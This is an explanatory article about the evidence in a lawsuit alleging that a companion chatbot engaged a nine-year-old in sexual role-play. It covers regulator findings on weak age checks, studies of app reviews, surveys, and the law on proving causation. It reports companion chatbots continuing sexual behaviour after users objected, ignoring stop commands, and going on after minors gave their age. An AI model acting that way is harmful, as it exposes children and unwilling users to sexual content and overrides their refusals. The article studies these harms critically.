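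The results are only indirect evidence about PolyBuzz. All the grooming conversations involved characters presented as adults, whereas the character in Connelly's case allegedly posed as a classmate. The youngest invented child was three years older than Connelly's daughter. Nelson tested PolyBuzz itself, but the conversations were not published.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned four companion services, including Character.AI, and reported in March 2026 that none had meaningful age checks. They relied mainly on users' own statements of their age or on app-store ratings. Some then made changes, and Character.AI removed chat from its service for under-18s. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* reports that testers in the United States also got past age restrictions easily and found harmful sexual role-play.

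Academic tests have mostly examined other dangers. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* excluded chatbots with pornographic content. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* describes a small pilot study in which simulated teenagers made harmful proposals to ten chatbots. The two companion chatbots among them endorsed the proposals in seven of twelve replies (58 percent), a small sample.

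### What users report

Reviews by users show that some companion chatbots make sexual advances even to people who object. For *AI-induced sexual harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 Google Play reviews of the companion app Replika, written between 2017 and 2023. They used software to pick out 35,105 negative reviews of moderate length, then had an AI model search these for complaints of sexual harassment. The model flagged 1,040, and human readers confirmed 800.

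In 177 of those reviews, users complained that Replika persisted with sexual behaviour, often after they had objected. In another 85, they said that safety measures, such as commands to stop, had failed. Only 21 reviewers said they were minors, though some of them reported that the chatbot had continued after they gave their age. Young children seldom write app reviews, so this count is a poor measure of how many had the same experience.

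The reviews don't show how often Replika behaved this way. Complaints of sexual harassment never made up more than 3 percent of reviews in any month, but most people who have a bad experience don't write a review, and the human readers did not look for complaints that the model had missed. The changes over time are more informative, because complaints rose after Replika began sending users sexual selfies in 2022 and fell sharply after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023. This suggests that the company's design choices strongly affected how often users met unwanted sexual behaviour, which supports Connelly's argument that such behaviour can be a design fault.

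Surveys give a rough idea of how common sexual chatbot conversations are among young people. In the Australian survey, 4 percent of teenagers who had used an assistant or companion said it had chatted with them about kissing or sex. The researchers did not ask children under 13 that question, and they did not know which conversations the teenagers had started. In the United States, 17 percent of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 said a chatbot had shown or told them something that was not OK for their age, which could mean violence or swearing as well as sex. Only a third of those children had told a trusted adult.

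Aura, which sells online safety software to families, gives a much higher estimate. According to Axios' *AI companions* (2025), Aura found that just over a third of children's companionship chats involved violence and that half of those also included sexual role-play. About one companionship chat in six would then include both. Aura's customers may not be typical, and the company benefits when parents worry.

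*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' accounts of relying too much on companion chatbots, describes a user whose chatbot continued a sexual role-play after the user said they were underage. Such accounts show that Connelly's allegations are plausible, but not how common such conversations are. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on Character.AI, leaves to future research how often chatbots become overtly sexual. It also suggests that minors may want characters their own age, which may explain why a nine-year-old would choose a classmate character.

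### Whether the conversations cause lasting harm

No published study appears to have followed young children after sexual conversations with a chatbot. Researchers could not ethically arrange such conversations, so they would have to compare children who had them with similar children who did not. The closest available evidence concerns pornography and sexual approaches by people online.

In 2016 the communication researchers Jochen Peter and Patti Valkenburg reviewed 20 years of studies on adolescents and pornography. They found that pornography use was linked to more permissive sexual attitudes and to sexual aggression, but concluded that the studies could not show whether pornography was the cause. In 2023 the psychologist Camille Mori and her colleagues combined studies of children and adolescents and found that those exposed to sexual content were more likely to show problematic sexual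 behaviour. Sexual abuse or poor supervision could explain part of that link, because either could lead to both the exposure and the behaviour.

Research on sexual approaches by people is closer to Connelly's allegations. In 1999 and 2000, Kimberly Mitchell, David Finkelhor and Janis Wolak surveyed 1,501 American internet users aged 10 to 17 by telephone. Nineteen percent had received an unwanted sexual solicitation online in the previous year. A quarter of those said an incident had left them very or extremely upset or afraid, and the younger ones were more likely to say so.

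Grooming, in which someone builds a child's trust to abuse them, can do more damage. In a 2017 study for the NSPCC, a British child-protection charity, young people whom abusers had targeted online described self-blame, nightmares and panic attacks. The interviews are good evidence of how such abuse can affect a child, but they can't show how many groomed children develop the same problems.

In some respects, a companion chatbot is more like a groomer than like a pornographic video. It answers the child by name, adapts to what she writes, and can flatter her for days. The child takes part, which might leave her feeling responsible. She may also think the character is real, even if the app displays a disclaimer that it isn't.

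But a chatbot cannot meet the child and is not designed to blackmail her with photographs. Much of the harm in abuse by people comes from physical danger or from betrayal by someone the child knew. A child who sees the conversation as a story might find it unpleasant and soon forget it. The research on solicitation therefore makes serious distress plausible, especially in a young child, but gives no reliable estimate of how likely or lasting it would be.

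### Reasons for doubt

Children who use chatbots heavily may often have had difficulties already. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54 percent of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of those who used it rarely or never. The group warned that loneliness might lead to AI use rather than result from it. In Australia, 17 percent of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used an AI companion, compared with 7 percent of children without a disability. A survey by the British charity Internet Matters also found that vulnerable children were more likely to use companions for friendship, as reported in The Decoder's *Vulnerable kids are nearly three times more likely to use companion AI*.

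Much of the alarming evidence comes from people who are campaigning for a cause or selling a product. ParentsTogether Action wants Character.AI limited to adults, and several reviewers of PolyBuzz sell monitoring software. Those interests are a good reason to check how they counted, but they don't make the transcripts false. The regulator's findings on age checks and the academic study of Replika reviews don't depend on campaigners.

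Companions may help some children too. In *A Responsive Present*, one user said that many teenagers use companions for comfort and creativity, and some users opposed total bans but supported stronger protection for minors. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* warns that tight restrictions could push users towards less regulated services. These are serious objections to banning all companions for teenagers, but they hardly justify letting a chatbot continue sexual role-play with a nine-year-old.

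Sceptics' arguments are strongest against broad claims that companion chatbots are damaging a generation. Connelly needs to prove only that particular conversations hurt one child, which she can do even if they would not have harmed most children. The distress must be serious, but it does not have to be permanent.

### Proving harm to one child

Lawyers in such cases distinguish general causation, which is whether sexual chatbot conversations can cause the kind of distress the girl allegedly has, from specific causation, which is whether they did so in her case. Connelly will probably need a child psychologist or psychiatrist to address both.

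The companies may try to exclude that expert before trial. In 2012 the California Supreme Court told trial judges to reject speculative expert opinions. A judge would be more likely to admit testimony from an expert who reasoned from research on solicitation, the content of the logs and an examination of the girl than from one who claimed to know the long-term effects of chatbot role-play on nine-year-olds.

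It is hard to prove from population statistics alone that a chatbot harmed a particular child. In a 1995 case over whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Ninth Circuit, applying California law, held that plaintiffs who relied on statistics had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. Suppose that 10 in 100 children develop a sleep problem anyway, and that 15 in 100 do so after some exposure. Only five of those 15 cases result from the exposure, so any one exposed child's problem probably has another cause. If the second figure were 25, the exposure would account for 15 of the 25 cases and would be the more likely cause. Nobody has such figures for chatbots, so Connelly will have to rely on evidence about her daughter.

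Her best evidence may be the timing of any sleep or behaviour problems. If school or medical records show that they began within days of the first sexual messages in the logs, a jury could reasonably connect the two, but problems that began months earlier would need another explanation.

Barmann reports that Connelly arranged therapy after seeing her daughter's behaviour change, but the published accounts leave unclear whether she noticed the change before she read the logs. If she did, and mentioned it to a teacher or relative at the time, it would be hard to argue that the shock of reading the logs had affected her memory.

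An expert would also check the logs for pressure, threats or instructions to keep secrets, and for signs that the girl was frightened or tried to stop. The companies will probably quote any passages in which she seems to enjoy the story. Those passages would not prove that she was unharmed, because groomed children may also seem willing and become distressed only later.

The therapist's early notes may carry more weight than later ones, because jurors may suspect that a lawsuit influenced what the family said by then. A remark by the girl herself connecting her distress to the chatbot would be stronger evidence than her mother's explanation at the first appointment. But a therapist can't record an app as a cause without knowing about it, and the therapist who saw Garcia's son was never told about the chatbot.

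The companies can ask the judge to let their own expert examine the girl. In California cases of alleged child sexual abuse, such an examination normally may not last more than three hours if the child is under 15. Connelly would want that limit to apply here, and the companies could reply that a chatbot's messages are not legally sexual abuse.

The companies' expert would look for other causes of the girl's distress, such as bullying, a family separation, an earlier trauma or disturbing videos from elsewhere. The companies might also argue that the adults' alarmed reaction upset her more than the chatbot did. A jury might partly accept that, but finding such messages would obviously alarm a parent.

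Any psychological difficulties the girl had before using the chatbot would not defeat the claim, because California law makes a defendant responsible for harm to an unusually vulnerable person even if someone less vulnerable would have been unharmed. If she already had anxiety and the conversations made it worse, the companies would owe damages only for the added harm. Experts would have to estimate how she would have been without the chatbot, and they could easily disagree.

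The lack of long-term research will probably have its greatest effect on the size of any award. To recover damages for future suffering, Connelly must show that her daughter is reasonably certain to experience it. Experts can describe a child's present symptoms much more confidently than they can predict how she will feel at 15 or 20.
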